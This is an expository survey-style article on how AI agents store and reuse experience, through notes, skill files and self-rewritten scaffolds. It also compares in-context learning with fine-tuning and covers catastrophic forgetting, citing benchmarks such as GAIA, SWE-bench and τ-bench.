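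Before making an edit to a skill permanent, the system invents a test case, runs the edited skill on it and has the judge score the result. If the edited skill fails, the system restores the old version. This should catch edits that break a skill outright. It is less likely to catch edits based on a wrong diagnosis, because the system writes both the edit and the test and may make the same mistake in each.

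Zhou and colleagues trained the router to predict which skill would work, because a skill can share a task's vocabulary and still be the wrong tool. They tested it on 140 artificial requests. Matching words put the right skill first for 32% of them, a general-purpose text-similarity model managed 54%, and their router 60%. The right skill was among the router's top ten 90% of the time. In complete runs, however, the success rates were 50%, 79% and 80%, so the special training added almost nothing to what the general-purpose model achieved. (The router's own weights did change during that training, although the main model's never did.)

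The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash. The baseline was the same agent with the same cycle, except that it could not diagnose faulty skills, rewrite them or create new ones. Zhou and colleagues let the full system practise on one set of questions and then tested it on others:

| Benchmark | Practice questions | Test questions | Baseline | Full system | Skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
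| GAIA (web research and tool use) | 100 | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 788 | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

Scores on the practice questions rose further, from 65.1% to 91.6% on GAIA, but the test scores are better evidence because the system repeatedly retried the practice questions after a judge with the answers had pointed out its errors.

The gain on GAIA is about nine questions out of 65, and its source is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the skills the agent had improved in practice went unused in the test, because no test question was similar enough. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 71 questions, and its source is clearer. The questions fall into academic subjects, and the agent often reused a skill it had refined on one biology question to answer another. The practice depended on a judge that knew the correct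 answers, which an agent in an ordinary job would rarely have.

### What a single lesson is worth

The previous section calculated the saving from a stored solution, assuming that the agent always finds the solution and that it stays correct. This constructed example drops both assumptions.

An agent spends $4 working out a lesson. Over the next 200 tasks the same situation comes up 10 times, and the agent recalls the lesson in 8 of them, saving $4 each time, or $32. Writing the lesson cost $0.10. The scaffold loads it into the context for every task at $0.05 a time, which comes to $10. The net value is

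$32 − $0.10 − $10 = $21.90

Now suppose the lesson is partly out of date. It still helps in those 8 tasks, but it misleads the agent in 10 others, and each mistake costs $3 to fix. The extra $30 leaves a net loss of $8.10. The lesson would still make a profit of $0.90 with seven such mistakes, but it would lose money with eight or more.

A correct lesson can also lose money. If the situation came up only twice, the lesson would save $8 and cost $10.10. It would then be better to store the lesson where a search can find it and load it only when the search returns it. For the stale lesson, loading it only in the 18 tasks it affects would cut the loading cost from $10 to $0.90. Ignoring the cost of the searches, the lesson would then make $1.00 instead of losing $8.10, but correcting it would be worth $30.

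The numbers are invented, but they show why a store needs maintenance. If an agent never deletes anything, every lesson it keeps adds a small burden to every task, and the few that have become wrong do much more harm.

### From transcripts to rewritten programs

An agent can store its experience as written lessons or in other forms, ranging from an unedited transcript to a change in the program that runs it.

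| Stored form | In the invoice example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The full transcript of the faulty entry | Loses no detail | The model has to read it all and draw the lesson again each time |
| Written lesson | "For this merchant, enter the amount due on the last page" | Short, and people can correct it | May be wrong or too broad |
| Skill file | Instructions and a script for invoices of several pages | Covers a whole procedure | The agent may choose the wrong skill |
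| Program code | A function that extracts the amount due | Runs the same way every time | Breaks when the layout changes |
| Scaffold change | A check on every entry before the agent saves it | Works without any retrieval | Affects tasks it does not suit |

The methods lower in the table leave the model less to decide each time it uses what it learned. A written lesson works only if the model reads and follows it, whereas a check in the scaffold runs even if the model would not have thought of it. This also makes an error in the scaffold more serious, because it affects every task.

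Researchers have tried most of these forms in coding agents, partly because the agents can run tests to check whether a change worked. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. MemCoder, which refines a memory built from a project's past code changes, raised its score from 68.4% to 77.8%. Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools as it works, raised its score from 70.6% to 75.4%. Each system's two scores come from a single paper, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the two systems.

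The best-known example of an agent that changes its own scaffold is SICA, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). It uses two frozen models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for harder reasoning. SICA keeps an archive of its earlier versions and their scores. In each round, the best version reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes it into the agent's code. The new version is then tested on the benchmarks and added to the archive.

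"Best" includes speed and cost as well as accuracy. For each problem the agent earns a utility of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with cost counted up to $10 and time up to 300 seconds. A problem solved for $2 in 120 seconds earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85, and a failure at the same cost and speed earns 0.35. If the agent runs out of time, it keeps only half.

SICA's score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so SICA soon wrote tools that edit just the relevant lines. It later built a tool that uses the structure of Python code to find where a program defines a name.

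The system did improve, but the 53% score probably overstates by how much. Robeyns and colleagues used the same 50 questions to choose between versions and to report the result, and they reported the best of 16 scores. The scores varied widely between rounds, falling from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rising to 53% and 51%. With 50 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction. But a rise of 36 points is too large for chance to explain.

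SICA gained little where its models were already strong. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the whole agent averaged 76% at the start and improved only slightly. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and made it worse. A better scaffold helped when the obstacle was clumsy tools, which were common in coding agents in 2025.

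SICA made its changes between rounds of benchmarks, which is closer to development than to learning on the job. Live-SWE-agent instead starts with a minimal scaffold and extends it while solving real software problems, according to another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues that for such agents, knowing that the model is frozen is little help in predicting how steadily the system will behave. Bobadilla-Suarez also argues that repeated revision brings diminishing returns as long as the agent can make only a fixed set of changes, but that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set. The paper proposes an experiment to test this idea, which Bobadilla-Suarez has not run.

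### Learning from a verdict and learning from the answer

Most jobs have no judge with the correct answers, so it matters how much an agent can learn from the feedback it ordinarily gets. *Learning on the Job*, from July 2026, compares two kinds of feedback. One is only a verdict, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved. The other adds a correction when the agent fails, as an expert reviewer might.

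The experiment used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent has to look up the rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The tasks are hard even when the prompt includes the necessary documents; the best published success rate in that setting is only about 40%.

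All three versions of the agent could search the policy documents. The baseline had only this search and kept no notes, while the other two also had a shared memory that started empty. Each version went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing one round before starting the next, so the two with memory could use what they had learned from a task when it came back. The simulated customer's replies varied between rounds.

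The agent wrote notes only after a conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived, which kept confident mistakes made mid-conversation out of the store. Each lesson had to take the form "when this situation arises, do that" and include the customer behaviour that distinguishes the situation from similar ones. The agent also saved each lesson with the question a future agent would likely ask when it needed that lesson. After a failure where the feedback was only a verdict, the agent could record what to avoid but was not allowed to guess the right action. After a correction, a program rejected any lesson that left out a decisive detail, such as the exact name of a product.

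| Agent's sources | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only (baseline) | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Policy documents and lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Policy documents and lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Policy documents and the other model's lessons | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The percentages are average success rates over four rounds. Both of the Mistral Large results given earlier, the 2.6-fold rise and the 22 newly solved tasks, came from the agent that received corrections, so it saw the verified solution after each failure. With verdicts alone, the success rate was 1.6 times the baseline and the agent solved 5 of the 84 tasks that the baseline had never solved, so most of the improvement came from seeing the solutions.

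The count of 22 probably includes some luck. The baseline solved 13 tasks in all, eight of them only once in four attempts. If it had run again, it might well have solved a few of the other 84 by chance.

In one respect the lessons were more than cached answers, because a new conversation with the customer could take a different course and the agent had to recognise the situation. The models also benefited from each other's lessons, because they solved different tasks. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's lessons than with its own, and even Sonnet, the stronger model, gained from Mistral's.

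But the lessons do not seem to have helped with different tasks. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, but the agents with memory did about as well in that round as the baseline. With Mistral Large, the baseline solved 6 of 97 tasks, the agent learning from verdicts solved 5, and the agent learning from corrections solved 9. *Learning on the Job* attributes this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that notes help when the same situation recurs, but it offers little support for broader claims.

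The memory did little harm to the agents' existing abilities. Of the 13 tasks that the Mistral Large baseline solved, the agent with verdicts solved 11 and the agent with corrections solved 10, losses small enough to be due to chance. The agent with corrections was less consistent. After passing a task, it passed the same task in the next round 65% of the time, while the agent with verdicts did so 88% of the time.

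Each version was run only once, and The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, ran the experiment itself, though it has released the data and code. The benchmark's feedback was also never late or wrong. In the bookkeeper's office, the three-week delay and the merchant's mistakes would make every step harder.

### Memory in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Memory in consumer assistants is simpler than in these research systems. It mostly records facts about the user, and it relies on the user to notice mistakes.

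During a conversation, Claude saves what it learns as topics, which are short files. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's old name once, and Claude gets it right in every later conversation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. An older version of the memory, which a few organisations still use, instead writes a summary of past chats every 24 hours.

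On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations. When the user asks about an earlier discussion, it retrieves relevant passages and links to the chats they came from. A project has its own memory, which Claude normally uses together with the user's general memory. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user chooses to include them. It never saves some details, such as financial account numbers, even on request. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, so a user who wants to remove a mistake has to delete it from the memory too.

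ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The original saved memories depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, and they went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who returns home from Singapore and asks for a takeaway that is still open. Using the outdated memory, ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore. The dreaming process is meant to prevent this by rewriting memories as time passes, for instance changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the trip is over.

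Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests of the change. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time improved most, from 52.2% to 75.1%, but ChatGPT still failed to allow for the passage of time in about a quarter of cases. The tests measured whether ChatGPT remembered its user correctly, not whether it got better at a task.

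Users see only part of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a memory summary that users can correct, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. The list of sources that can appear under a reply may also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete anything. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete it, delete the chat where it first came up, and clear it from any files or connected apps.

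Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls personalised insights. Users can view, edit and delete a summary of these insights, and can delete a chat to stop Gemini using it for this purpose. The Personal Intelligence feature also lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube. If a wrong detail came from one of these, Google tells users to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions the detail. Otherwise, Gemini might find it again in the app or the chats. Changes to an email or photo may take days to affect Gemini's replies.

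In all three products, then, correcting a fact in one place can leave the old version in others. For the bookkeeper, correcting the note about the timber merchant might not be enough if an old chat still contains the mistake.

The companies' coding agents come closer to the loop in the research systems because they keep notes about how to do the work. At the start of each session, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md files, in which people set out a project's rules, and notes that Claude has written itself. Claude bases these notes on corrections it receives and on what it discovers, such as the command that builds a program or the cause of a recurring fault. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loaded only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, which limited how much of the context they could fill. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also carry preferences,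 routines and known pitfalls from one task to the next. This feature was off by default in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying on these notes for anything that must always happen. OpenAI tells teams to put required rules in a separate file or in the project's documentation. Anthropic says Claude treats even the rules people write as "context, not enforced configuration". To guarantee that an action is blocked, a developer has to add a hook, a small program that runs before Claude uses a tool.

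## What stored text cannot teach a frozen model

Better search can bring more written lessons into a frozen model's context, but it can't improve the model itself. Some researchers think this limits how much notes can help, however well an agent writes them.

### Competence with and without the note

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) distinguish stored text, which they call a memo, from internalised memory, a lasting change in the model itself. Removing the notes shows which one a system has. The bookkeeper's assistant enters the timber merchant's invoices correctly while the note about the last page is in its context, but repeats its old mistake without the note. Its competence is assisted, meaning that the system has improved without the model improving. A human bookkeeper who had dealt with the merchant for a year could carry on without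 the notebook, because that competence is internalised. In ordinary use, a failed search has the same effect on an agent as removing its notes.

Xu and colleagues compare such an agent to a novice with a growing file. They cite a 1981 study by Chi and others in which physics novices grouped problems by visible features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. But a note can contain a principle as easily as a case, and Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can apply a general rule it reads. Whether stored text counts as "memory" is largely a matter of definition. They also prove a theorem about performance, which matters more than this question of definition.

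### A bound on what stored examples can do

The theorem concerns a field with k basic concepts, in which the right answer for any two depends on how they combine. A pharmacist, for example, must know how each drug interacts with each medical condition. The simplified version uses a single list of concepts, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has stored the correct answers for n of these pairs, and the test draws pairs at random from all N.

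For a stored pair, the agent looks up the answer and is always right. For a new pair, the frozen model can retrieve related examples and reason about them for as long as it likes, but the theorem assumes that its accuracy never exceeds some cap ᾱ, which is below 1. Its overall accuracy is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy A, the agent therefore has to store at least

n ≥ N × (A − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

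pairs. Fifty concepts give 1,225 pairs. If ᾱ is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, so the agent needs at least 919 stored pairs. With a hundred concepts it would need 3,713 of 4,950. The number depends heavily on ᾱ:

| Cap on accuracy for new pairs (ᾱ) | Stored pairs needed for 90% accuracy, out of 1,225 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,072 |
| 0.6 | 919 |
| 0.8 | 613 |
| 0.89 | 112 |
| 0.9 | None |

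Once the model can reach the target on new pairs by itself, the bound vanishes. The theorem calculates how many examples frozen models must store if they are bad at new combinations, but it does not show that they are. Xu and colleagues say that better prompts, longer contexts or a rule worked out in context can all raise ᾱ, which can be measured on held-out pairs. They expect it to stay low where the rule was missing from the model's training, such as a clinical protocol newer than the model or a company's own legal conventions.

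### The learner on the other side of the comparison

Storing 919 pairs is a disadvantage only if some other learner needs fewer. Xu and colleagues compare the frozen model with a learner that adjusts its parameters and knows in advance that the true rule belongs to a certain family. The family has a complexity d, which for yes-or-no answers is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples this learner needs is at most proportional to

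(d × ln(1/δ) + ln(1/β)) / δ

where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the chance that it fails to achieve that. The number of concepts does not appear, so a simple rule costs the same to learn for fifty concepts as for five thousand.

The worked example is a rule from modular arithmetic: multiply two numbers, add a secret constant c, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the prime is 101, and 7 and 9 give 80, then c is 17, because 7 × 9 = 63. From that single example, the learner has the whole rule and can work out that 20 and 30 give 11.

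But this learner already knew the form of the rule. A frozen model that also knew it could find c from the same example and save "c is 17" in its notes. Xu and colleagues get their gap by assuming that frozen models are poor at modular arithmetic. That is a strange assumption to rely on, because an agent can write and run a program to do the arithmetic.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption of a simple rule. As a rough estimate, taking the formula's omitted constant factor as 1, with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a rule family of complexity 1 needs about 53 examples, far below the frozen model's minimum of 919. For a family of complexity 50, the guarantee requires about 1,181 examples, which is more than that minimum. If the answers follow no rule, Xu and colleagues can prove that a frozen model will only guess on new pairs, but so will any other learner. If the answers do follow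 a rule, they can prove a cap on the frozen model only under extra conditions. Otherwise, the cap has to be measured.

Fine-tuning a language model may also fall well short of this ideal learner. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Ye and others that 90% of the parameter changes in ordinary supervised fine-tuning added nothing to a model's knowledge. Their best evidence for their own position is ParamMem, a 2026 system by Yao and others. Agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, and the lead grew on types of question they had not practised. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign of the effect's direction, because the comparison did not give both methods equal computing power. They have not tested their claim on a frontier model.

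### Byrnes's argument about fixed networks

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes usually illustrates continual learning with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years becoming an expert. In both cases, each lesson changes the learner, and later lessons build on that change.

In a thought experiment by Byrnes, a program called a deep Q-network starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, trains on a record of the whole process until it can predict each next move. Its developers then freeze the transformer and let it continue playing. Byrnes says the deep Q-network might keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it plays far better than anything in the record, but the frozen transformer will not.

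The deep Q-network improves because a program keeps changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes an input. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search through all possible programs, identify the learning algorithm it was observing, and run it. Training a transformer only finds the fixed network that most closely imitates the learner. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, changing the weights each time.

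Byrnes applies the same idea to language models by imagining one trained on text with no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it. Its developers then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the books do not answer directly. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. The network has to build each of these ideas on the last within a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. A human beginner finds the textbooks just as baffling at first, but weeks of study change the beginner's brain until the material makes sense.

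Byrnes limits the claim in several ways. He does not infer that language models are unintelligent or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He allows that future models might match what a sealed group of human geniuses could do in a minute, because activations can imitate a few steps of weight change. His doubts are about what the group could do in a hundred years. The argument also doesn't cover a system that trains models on their own output, since that would change the weights. (Byrnes doubts that such a system would produce useful new concepts either, but for separate reasons.)

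Byrnes's prediction is about building on a large set of concepts that were not in the training text. Frozen models' recent successes in mathematics are less direct evidence against it than they might seem, because a proof can be new and still use concepts that were in that text.

### Writing, practice and in-context reinforcement learning

A language model can extend its computation by writing tokens and reading them back. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, the chain of computation may be a million steps long, because each token can depend on the ones before it. But each token carries much less information than the internal state that produced it. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits, while the internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

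One respondent to Byrnes thought a model could still get a new idea through this bottleneck by writing a good explanation of, say, a matrix. When the model read the explanation back, its early layers could turn it into something the later layers could use. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that anything the model writes only makes the textbook longer. The respondent replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own layers, notice when one wasn't working, and try another. This process might be slow and messy, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

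Neither of them had experimental evidence. But once the model can write, its number of layers no longer strictly limits how far it can reason. Byrnes's case then depends on how much understanding is lost when it is put into words, which is close to Patel's complaint about teaching the saxophone through written notes.

Developers could also train note-taking itself by using the training scheme in *Prosaic Continual Learning* to score a long series of runs, so that models learn to correct and delete their notes as well as write them. The essay points out that a day's work is very little data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on it may bring out something the model already knows, but is unlikely to teach anything new reliably. The essay also imagines models being released a day or even an hour apart, at which point note-taking plus retraining would amount to continual learning. That is true, but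 only because retraining would change the weights, which Byrnes says is necessary.

Another reply is based on in-context reinforcement learning, in which researchers train a transformer on records of other agents learning, freeze it, and test whether it can improve at a new task by trial and error. A respondent cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which the frozen transformer's score rises faster than that of the agent it was trained on. Byrnes suspected that the training data included later and better play by that agent than the graph showed. If so, the transformer might have learned how to play the game rather than how to learn, and the respondent agreed that the graph could not rule this out. The respondent had a higher opinion of OmniRL, which was trained on randomly generated tasks and then improved at unfamiliar ones, though it did not beat a decent conventional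 learner.

A frozen network can probably do some learning by trial and error, but nobody in the exchange produced a case of one going far beyond its teachers. Byrnes suggested testing for this by ending the training record well before the teacher stops improving, then seeing whether the student plays better than anything in that record.

### Models that lack the relevant knowledge

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest test used talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The researchers gave a series of such models a few random Python functions as examples and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of the problems, and the number rose slowly with more training computation. But every correct answer was either one simple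 line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, but they had already read a great deal of Python. The result fits Byrnes's prediction but is a weak test of it, because the models saw only a few examples and no textbook, and talkie is weak in other ways. It does worse than its modern twin even on questions that make sense for 1930, probably in part because its training text came from poor scans of old books. Some later text also got into its training data, since talkie knows about the United Nations. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, and they thought enough old text existed for one as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model with a Python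 textbook in its context would be a better test.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million weights without any human language. The training sequences came from small random programs, with a new program for every sequence, so the network could predict the next byte only by inferring from the earlier bytes how that program behaved. They then froze the network and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. A byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing takes eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed only 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. It also compressed source code, DNA and speech better than gzip and PPMd, two conventional compression programs.

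This is strong evidence against the broad claim that a model can use only what is already in its weights. The weights held a general way of learning sequences, and everything the network knew about English came from the context. But much of the predictability of the next byte comes from spelling, common words and repeated phrases, and the experiment does not show that the network could answer a question about an article. On the binary digits of π, which follow a definite rule, it never did better than chance. Its design also differs from the transformers Byrnes has in mind, because three-quarters of its layers carry a running state from one byte to the next. Its training sequences were about as long as the test articles, so the experiment cannot show whether it would keep learning over much longer sequences.

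### Context and fine-tuning on the same data

Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that it will understand new material better. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts by fine-tuning and by placing them in its context, then tested it on conclusions that follow from those facts. In one set, the training text gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as the director of an imaginary film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when it had the facts in its context. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong because it chose other names it had been trained to produce.

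Learning from context also worked better than learning in the weights on syllogisms made of nonsense words and, by a smaller margin, on a larger body of invented knowledge about 110 categories. It did better again on a made-up mathematical procedure whose test required combining familiar rules in new ways. That task is close to the one in the theorem, where learning in the weights is supposed to have the advantage. Both methods did poorly when the training text's only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

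To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training material in context and write down what followed from it, including the reversed facts. They then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with everything in its context, and often better. The weights could store the conclusions, but a model had to draw them in context first. *Latent learning* (2025) makes the related argument that a memory of particular episodes complements learning in the weights because it allows more flexible reuse of experience.

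Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, obtained a result more favourable to changing the weights. They taught artificial languages to 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, using strings of symbols generated by a grammar. The test was whether a model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. When the examples were given in context, where some models had room for only 32, the average scores for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

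Fine-tuning usually did better with equal numbers of examples too, although in-context learning came close in three of the models. When the test changed the rules of the grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. In-context learning did worst when the strings consisted of tokens that were rare in the models' training data, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to this. The difference gives Byrnes some support, because it suggests that how well a model learns from its context depends on what its weights already represent. However, the models are small by late 2026 standards, and Ghosh and colleagues expect larger ones to learn better in context.

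These results are compatible because Lampinen and colleagues asked models to draw consequences from facts, while Ghosh and colleagues asked them to absorb a pattern from many examples. Comparisons with retrieval are mixed as well. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and others that tested questions requiring models to combine several new facts. Retrieval helped substantially, but supervised fine-tuning had the highest accuracy overall.

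Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, provide a common measure for context and weights. They count how many bits some data save a model when it predicts the right answer. Saving one bit means giving that answer twice the probability. For both methods, the average saving is

gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The information stored is what the context or the new weights contain about the question. Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations, such as the format of the answers. Even examples with random labels can provide it. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best one possible from what it has stored.

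If all the data fit in a transformer's context window, the context already contains all their information about the question. Fine-tuning cannot store more than that, so it can add at most the context's decoding loss, which is what the model loses by using its context imperfectly. If the data don't fit, fine-tuning can also use information missing from the context. Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer that learned regression tasks. When the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. With a window of 8 examples, fine-tuning improved the predictions once there were 128 examples to learn from. With a window of 16, it needed 256.

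Fine-tuning on a text can work better than putting it in the context window, even when all of it fits. Four passages of Shakespeare fit in the window of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but fine-tuning on them lowered its prediction loss by a further 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. GPT-2 was therefore failing to use at least that much of the information in its context.

Xu and colleagues' theorem and Byrnes's argument both concern decoding loss. When ᾱ is low even though the stored examples contain enough information to work out the rule, the model is failing to use that information. Byrnes in effect predicts that this loss will be very large for a truly new field, and that more text will not reduce it. Enlarging the store would not address the theorem or the argument. Both depend on how well a fixed network can use text about things it has never learned, which has to be measured for each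 model and kind of material.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that could disprove their claim about performance. An agent works in one field for many sessions, encountering each concept only in isolation, and then answers questions that combine the concepts. The experiment compares four versions of the agent built on the same model. One retrieves past episodes, one retrieves written rules, one trains its weights on its experience, and one combines retrieval with training. All four get the same examples, computing power, tokens, response time and storage. If a version with fixed weights consistently matches the versions that update theirs, Xu and colleagues accept that their claim is false for that field.

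They would also score each version with the relevant note withheld. That score would show what the weights had learned, but not which system works better, because a frozen model necessarily loses anything stored only in that note.

Testing Byrnes's prediction requires a capable model trained without linear algebra or some other large body of ideas. One copy would study textbooks on the missing subject with fixed weights and unlimited notes, while another would be trained on the same books. If the copy with notes solved hard problems that the books leave open, and kept building on its own results for months, Byrnes would be wrong. If it stalled while the retrained copy kept going, longer contexts and better notes would look like the wrong remedy. Both copies might also fail, since a few textbooks are very little to train on, and the result would then reflect the shortage of data more than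 the choice between notes and weights.

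## Changing the weights after release

If Byrnes is right, a model can build on a large body of new ideas only by changing its weights. Fine-tuning a finished model is routine, but it is much harder to do so repeatedly, using the messy records of ordinary work, without making the model worse at other things.

Suppose a developer wants the bookkeeper's assistant to learn about the timber merchant's invoices this way. The developer first has to choose what to train on. The logs hold thousands of entries, and a model trained on all of them would learn its old mistakes too. The developer also needs a training signal, some measure of which outputs to make more likely. The logs record what the assistant did but only occasionally what it should have done. An entry the bookkeeper didn't comment on may have been right, or nobody may have checked it.

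The developer must decide which weights may change and test the updated model before it replaces the old version. A bad note about timber invoices affects only the tasks that load it, but a weight update on the same subject can affect the model's arithmetic or French. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training material.

### How new training overwrites old

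Even a model with two weights can suffer catastrophic forgetting. Suppose its output is

w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

In task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Training on this task leaves both weights at 1. In task B the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model's output is 1, so training raises w₁ to 3. It leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the error. The model now gets task B right, but its output on task A has gone from 2 to 4.

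The model would get both tasks right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training that alternated between the tasks would find those values. Training on task B alone does not find them, because nothing in its data shows that w₂ should fall.

In a language model, far more tasks share each weight. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that every weight in a transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers helps process every token. Updating any of these weights can therefore change the model's response to any later input.

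The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. The developer has to keep the old data, some of which may be private, and the amount to replay grows as the model is trained on more. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them.

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that forgetting is harder to prevent in a more general model. It draws on Beren Millidge's argument that the parts of a network exchange information through internal representations. If training changes the signal one part sends for "danger", the parts that receive it are still tuned to the old one. A model that handles only insurance claims has fewer such connections to disturb. The argument is plausible, but Baseten offers no measurements and has a commercial interest, because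 it hosts specialised models for other companies.

The training signal also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of text the developer supplies, even text the model would almost never have written, and this can require large changes. Reinforcement learning makes the better of the model's own attempts more likely, so it tends to find a solution closer to the original model. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

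drift = average of ln(p_new / p_old)

The average is over tokens the new model writes, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give each token. If the new model gave every token it wrote twice the probability the old model did, the drift would be ln 2, about 0.69.

Training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics and then on HoVer-hard, a task in which it must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Its accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 training steps and stayed there until the run ended at step 400. The same model without the mathematics training learned the task. A model trained on physics first was less affected and reached 19.9%.

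### Training a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B 32 columns wide and A 32 rows deep, the addition has only 327,680, about 2% as many.

LoRA trains fewer weights, but its update, B × A, still acts on every token, so what the model learns is not isolated. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Biderman and others, which found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

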